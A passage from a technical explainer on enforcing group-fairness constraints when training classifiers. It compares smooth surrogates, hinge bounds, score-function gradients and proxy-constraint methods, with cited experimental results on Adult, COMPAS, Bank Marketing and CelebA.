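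SearchFair's result on Adult is weaker than it looks, because its model was close to one that predicts a low income for everyone. Such a model also has an error of 24%, and it has no gap between groups because it accepts nobody. This problem resembles the inaction trap in theorem proving.

The linear substitute did work in some cases. On Dutch census data with a linear model, it cut the gap from 17 points to 3. It also improved when Lohaus and colleagues chose the other training settings by measuring the fairness of the resulting models. The linear methods then matched SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear model. Choosing settings this way again relies on the exact rule, this time to choose between finished models.

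### Why convex bounds don't rescue the substitute

In 2019, Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the step with hinges that always lie above it, so that a small substitute gap would guarantee a small true gap. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model satisfied the resulting constraints when they were set to guarantee a true gap of 113 points or less. The constraints that a model could satisfy therefore only guaranteed a gap below some limit higher than 113 points, which is true of every model because no gap can exceed 100 points.

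No model can pass both halves of a two-sided rule at a useful limit when hinges replace the real decisions. For a score s, the hinge for acceptance is max(0, 1 + s) and the hinge for rejection is max(0, 1 − s). These add up to at least 2, whereas a real decision counts as either one acceptance or one rejection, for a total of 1. A two-sided rule needs one bound on how far A is ahead and another on how far B is ahead. The two bounds add up to at least 200 points for any model, so at least one of them is always 100 points or more.

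### Substitutes that stay between 0 and 1

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) traced much of the problem to people whose scores lie far from the boundary. Under a linear substitute, a person with a score of 30 counts as much as 30 people with a score of 1. In two of their three datasets, more than 5% of people had such extreme scores, and the models accepted almost all of them.

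A sigmoid avoids this because each person counts for at most 1, but it must also be steep. In the eight-person example, the true gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 50 points. An ordinary sigmoid gives smoothed rates of 44% and 56%, a gap of 12 points. Multiplying the scores by 5 before applying the sigmoid gives 25.5% and 74.5%, a gap of 49 points.

Yao and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers. The Bank Marketing task is to predict who will sign up for a deposit, with groups defined by age. The COMPAS task is to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, with groups defined by race. The table shows the demographic parity gap on new data, in percentage points, with standard deviations:

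| Substitute | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Linear | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 3.7 ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Scaled sigmoid | 2.9 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |

Even the linear substitute removed most of the gap here, a much better result than on CelebA. The scaled sigmoid did better still, but its models were 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the linear ones. Part of its lead may therefore come from a stronger push towards fairness rather than from a better substitute. Its lead over the linear substitute is larger than the scatter between runs only on Adult.

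They also tried correcting the substitute between rounds of training, by multiplying one group's smoothed values by a factor that made the substitute gap equal to the exact one. This lowered the true gap for the linear substitute on all three datasets (from 6.0 to 5.3 points on Adult), but gave mixed results for the sigmoids, which needed less correction.

### The 2025 reply: smooth, bounded and enforced as a limit

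Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, argue that smoothing itself is sound and that the trouble comes from loose substitutes and penalties. They give up convexity and use either a steep sigmoid or a "smoothed step", a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. They also enforce the substitute as a hard constraint. At each training step, a solver looks for the best change to the model that satisfies a local approximation of the constraint.

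With such a substitute, a small smoothed gap does guarantee a small true one. Suppose every smoothed decision lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the smoothed acceptance rates differ by at most ε. The true gap is then at most

(ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, this bound is about 3 points. Khatti and colleagues state it as ε + γ, which is almost the same for small gaps but slightly too low in general. If everyone in A has a smoothed value of 0.9 and everyone in B has 0.1, the smoothed gap is 80 points and their bound is 90, but the classifier accepts all of A and none of B, a gap of 100. The linear substitute has no such bound because its values have no upper limit.

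Khatti and colleagues' main test used a ratio rule, the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, which requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. On Adult, the true labels have a ratio of only 36%. With an ordinary sigmoid, the resulting ratio was far from the one they requested. When they multiplied the scores by 50, both substitutes met the requested ratio almost exactly wherever the limit was tight enough to affect the model, which on Adult began at a requested ratio between 30% and 40%. A linear substitute could also produce fairer models, but there was no simple way to tell which limit on the substitute would give a ratio of 80%.

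The four-fifths model was 81.4% accurate on Adult. Adding a second fairness rule lowered accuracy to 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% of a model that rejects everyone. The other dataset, on law students, is a weak test because accepting everyone would have been 89.1% accurate with equal acceptance rates across groups, and the fair model was 90.1% accurate.

On Adult, the larger problem, a run took an average of 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the linear substitute. Khatti and colleagues did not find that multiplying the scores made training harder. They concede that firm limits add some computation, but argue that these limits avoid the many runs otherwise needed to tune a penalty weight. Their main experiments used all 26,048 training records at every step. Small batches would make the gradient noisier, as with the robot's sharpened substitute, but they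 report a similar match between the requested and achieved ratios in runs with small batches.

A smooth substitute can enforce a group rule as long as it is bounded and steep and the trainer checks the exact rate at the end.

### The exact route: a squared gap is not an average of rewards

To use the score function, the trainer makes the classifier a random policy that accepts applicant x with probability π(accept | x; θ). Let D be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The gradient of group A's acceptance rate is then

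∇r_A = E_A[ D · ∇ log π(D | x; θ) ]

where E_A is the average over applicants in group A. This estimate needs no smoothing and has no bias. The same goes for group B, and therefore for the difference between them.

However, a trainer who wants equal rates has to push the gap towards zero from either side, and the usual way is to penalise its square. (Replacing a firm limit with a penalty for missing it is sometimes called "relaxing" the constraint too, though it involves no smoothing.) The gradient of the squared gap is

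∇(gap²) = 2 · gap · (∇r_A − ∇r_B)

Accepting someone from group A can now help or hurt, depending on which group is ahead, which in turn depends on the decisions about everyone else. A fixed reward for each person can't represent this dependence.

The trainer has to estimate both the gap and the gradient, and using the same batch for both biases their product. A batch with unusually many acceptances from group A distorts both estimates together. The average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance. This covariance is the bias, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people per group.

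Sampling noise inflates the penalty as well. For a group with acceptance rate r, the variance of the rate measured in a batch of n people from that group is r(1 − r)/n. With 50 people per group and true rates of 50% in both, the policy is fair, but the expected squared gap in a batch is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, which is the square of a real 10-point gap.

The bias also has a direction. Suppose everyone in a group has the same probability r of acceptance, and the trainer uses r as the baseline. The bias in the gradient with respect to the group's log-odds is then

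2r(1 − r)(1 − 2r)/n

This is positive for rates below 50%, so training pushes those rates down and pushes rates above 50% up. Accepting nobody or everybody removes the noise and so lowers the penalty. At a rate of 20% with 50 people per group, the push is as strong as that from a real gap of 1.2 points, but it lowers both groups' rates together, which is tolerable. A random batch of 100 from the Bank Marketing data contains on average only five people from the smaller group, and with five the push on that group is ten times as strong.

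The trainer can remove the bias from using a single batch by measuring the gap in one batch and the gradient in another, independent batch. Their errors are then unrelated, so their product is correct on average. The estimate is still noisy, because with 50 people per group the measured gap has a standard error of 10 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 5,000 people per group. Control variates could make the gradient factor less noisy, but they would not in general remove the single-batch bias.

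Squaring the gap in a smooth substitute creates the same difficulty. Khatti and colleagues prove that batches with a fixed number of people from each group give an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gap, but the proof does not extend to the squared gap, which they use as the penalty in their comparison with firm limits.

Rules about what a generative model produces work the same way. If an image generator should show women in half of its pictures of doctors, even a perfect generator has an average squared error of 0.005 in batches of 50 pictures, equivalent to missing the target by about 7 percentage points.

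### Policy gradients for long-term fairness

The exact route is most useful when decisions change the people they affect. For example, granting a loan improves the borrower's credit record if they repay and worsens it if they default. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) call a policy fair if the expected total gain in qualifications over the whole sequence of decisions is the same for both groups.

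Their gradient has the form given above, but replaces the acceptance D with an estimate of the qualification a person will gain from this decision onwards. They add the squared gap as a penalty to a version of PPO that limits each update by penalising drift from the old policy. The method splits every minibatch by group and computes the difference between the two averages.

The method does not differentiate through people's reactions, so the lender needs no smooth model of how a rejected applicant behaves next year. But estimating the gap and its gradient from the same minibatch introduces the same bias as in the loan example. This bias could matter more here, because total gains over many steps vary more than a single yes or no. Measuring the gap on separate rollouts would remove it.

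Lear and Zhang also divide the gap into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through people's later qualifications, and a part that comes from the environment alone. A lender could use this division to judge whether equal treatment today would be enough to close the gap over time.

### Proxy constraints, step by step

Fixing a penalty weight on the signed gap in advance avoids the square, so each decision again has its own reward. With a weight of 0.5, every acceptance from A lowers the reward by 0.5 and every acceptance from B raises it by 0.5, averaged within each group. The trainer then has to find the right weight. SearchFair showed that the exact rule can be used to do this, but each candidate weight requires a full training run.

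Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight during a single run. They start from the standard method for constrained problems, which minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of the violations while raising the weights on any constraint that is broken. Updating the model requires the derivative of each violation, so they use a smooth substitute, the proxy constraint, for that step. They use the exact rule to update the weights, because this requires only the violation's value, which the trainer can get by counting.

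Suppose a lender may have a gap of at most 5 points. In its simplest form, the method repeats four steps:

1. Take the current weight, say 0.50.
2. Move the model a small step down the gradient of the ordinary loss plus 0.50 times the smooth violation.
3. Count actual acceptances. If the exact gap is 12 points, the model exceeds the limit by 7.
4. Change the weight in proportion to the exact violation. With a rate of 2, it rises by 2 × 0.07 to 0.64.

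Later in training, the exact gap may be down to 3 points while the substitute still gives 9. The exact gap is then 2 points below the limit, so the weight falls from 0.64 to 0.60. If the substitute also controlled the weight, the weight would keep rising and the lender would overcorrect.

The same change would help the robot that settled at 1.02 m because its trainer had capped the average smooth loss. If the exact rule controlled the weight, the robot would settle at 0.9 m, because its only parameter would stop moving when the true rate reached the cap. A model with thousands of parameters can comply in many ways, and the substitute still influences which one training finds.

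### What the guarantee covers

In the version with a proof, the weights on the loss and on the m constraints always add up to 1. After each check, the method updates them to keep "swap regret" low, which means that, in hindsight, no fixed exchange, such as always moving the weight on one constraint to another, would have raised the exact penalties by much.

Cotter and colleagues prove that the result nearly satisfies the exact constraints, with an average violation of at most

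ε / λ₁

where ε measures the remaining swap regret and λ₁ is the average weight on the ordinary loss. With a convex loss and convex substitutes, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The exact constraints need not be convex or even continuous.

The accuracy guarantee is weaker, because it only ensures that the result is nearly as good as the best model that satisfies the smooth constraints, which may be much worse than the best model that satisfies the exact ones. The theory also assumes that each substitute lies above the rule it replaces and that some model satisfies all the substitutes with room to spare. Otherwise λ₁ may be close to zero, making the bound on violations too loose to be useful. Hinges violate the second assumption when the demographic parity gap has a two-sided limit, because no model can satisfy both hinges. For neural networks, the proof requires a procedure that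 finds a nearly optimal model at every step, which ordinary gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do.

The guarantee is also for a random mixture of models, not a single model. When the problem isn't convex, there may be no single model and set of weights at which training settles, and it can alternate between a model that favours A by 10 points and one that favours B by 10. Flipping a coin between them for each applicant gives an average gap of zero, but two identical applicants may then get different answers. A lender who flips the coin once and uses the chosen model for everyone has a gap of 10 points.

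Cotter and colleagues make the mixture smaller with a second stage. They save models throughout training, measure each one's loss and exact constraint violations, and solve a linear program for the best mixture. With m constraints, this mixture needs at most m + 1 models, so four constraints need at most five. For users who cannot accept random decisions, they suggest averaging or voting among these few models, but this comes without a guarantee.

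### How well proxy constraints worked

On Adult, they required that the acceptance rate among qualified people in each of four groups be at least 95% of the rate among all qualified people. "Qualified" here means having an income above $50,000. The groups were women, men, Black people and white people. These are the results on new data for the two groups that fell short without a constraint:

| Training | Error | Women's rate, relative to all | Black people's rate, relative to all |
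|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge controls model and weight | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge controls model, exact rule controls weight | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The hinge alone overshot the target and raised the error by more than a percentage point. When the exact rule controlled the weight, the rates ended close to the limit and the error stayed the same. Both constrained results are mixtures of three models. The second mixture met the 95% limit on the training data but narrowly missed it on new people. Enforcing the rule exactly in training does not guarantee that it will hold for people the model has not seen, and a model that stops right at the limit has no margin if the rates differ on new people.

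*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper, compared more versions on more data. The Bank Marketing runs required similar acceptance rates across five age groups, and the other two required equal opportunity. Each cell gives the error on new data, then the largest violation in percentage points. A negative violation means the model stayed within every limit.

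| Training | Bank Marketing | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.4%, 1.5 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 31.1%, 10.8 |
| Hinge only, mixture | 9.5%, −0.3 | 14.4%, 0.3 | 36.8%, 2.8 |
| Exact weights, version with proof, mixture | 9.5%, 0.2 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 31.7%, 1.1 |
| Exact weights, simple version, mixture | 9.5%, −0.2 | 14.3%, 0.6 | 31.5%, 1.5 |
| Exact weights, simple version, best single model | 9.5%, −0.6 | 14.3%, −0.2 | 31.0%, −0.9 |

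Exact weights helped most clearly on COMPAS, where the hinge-only mixture's error rate was nearly six percentage points higher than the unconstrained model's, while the exact-weight versions' error rates were barely higher. On the other two datasets, all the error rates were about the same. On Bank Marketing, the final hinge-only model predicted that nobody would sign up.

The version with the proof was not the best in practice. On Adult, its mixture was as unfair to new people as the unconstrained model, and it exceeded the limit by 1.8 points even on the training data. The simple version has no guarantee, but its best single model kept within every limit on all three datasets, which is encouraging for users who cannot deploy a random mixture. But the COMPAS test set has only 1,225 people, and an equal opportunity rule counts only some of them in each group, so differences of a few points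 there may be due to chance.

Lohaus and colleagues independently compared proxy constraints with SearchFair and found the two about equally fair. On CelebA with a linear model, proxy constraints left a gap of 5 points, compared with 21 for the linear substitute and 2 for SearchFair.

A fairness rule can be flawed even when it is enforced exactly. Cotter and colleagues warn about limits that depend on the model's overall rate, such as "no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the average". If the average is 8%, a group at 11% breaks the rule. Training can satisfy the rule by producing more false positives in the other groups until the average reaches 8.8%. Cotter and colleagues prefer limits stated as a difference in percentage points, which weaken the incentive to do this.

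None of these experiments trained a classifier with a score-function gradient. Combining that gradient with weights controlled by the exact rule would remove the smooth substitute. Each step would also avoid the bias of the squared gap, as long as the weights came from earlier or separate batches. For ordinary classifiers, the extra noise may outweigh these benefits, since the smooth gradient already works well once the exact rule controls the weights. The score-function gradient would make more sense in lending or hiring over time, where nobody has a differentiable model of how people respond.
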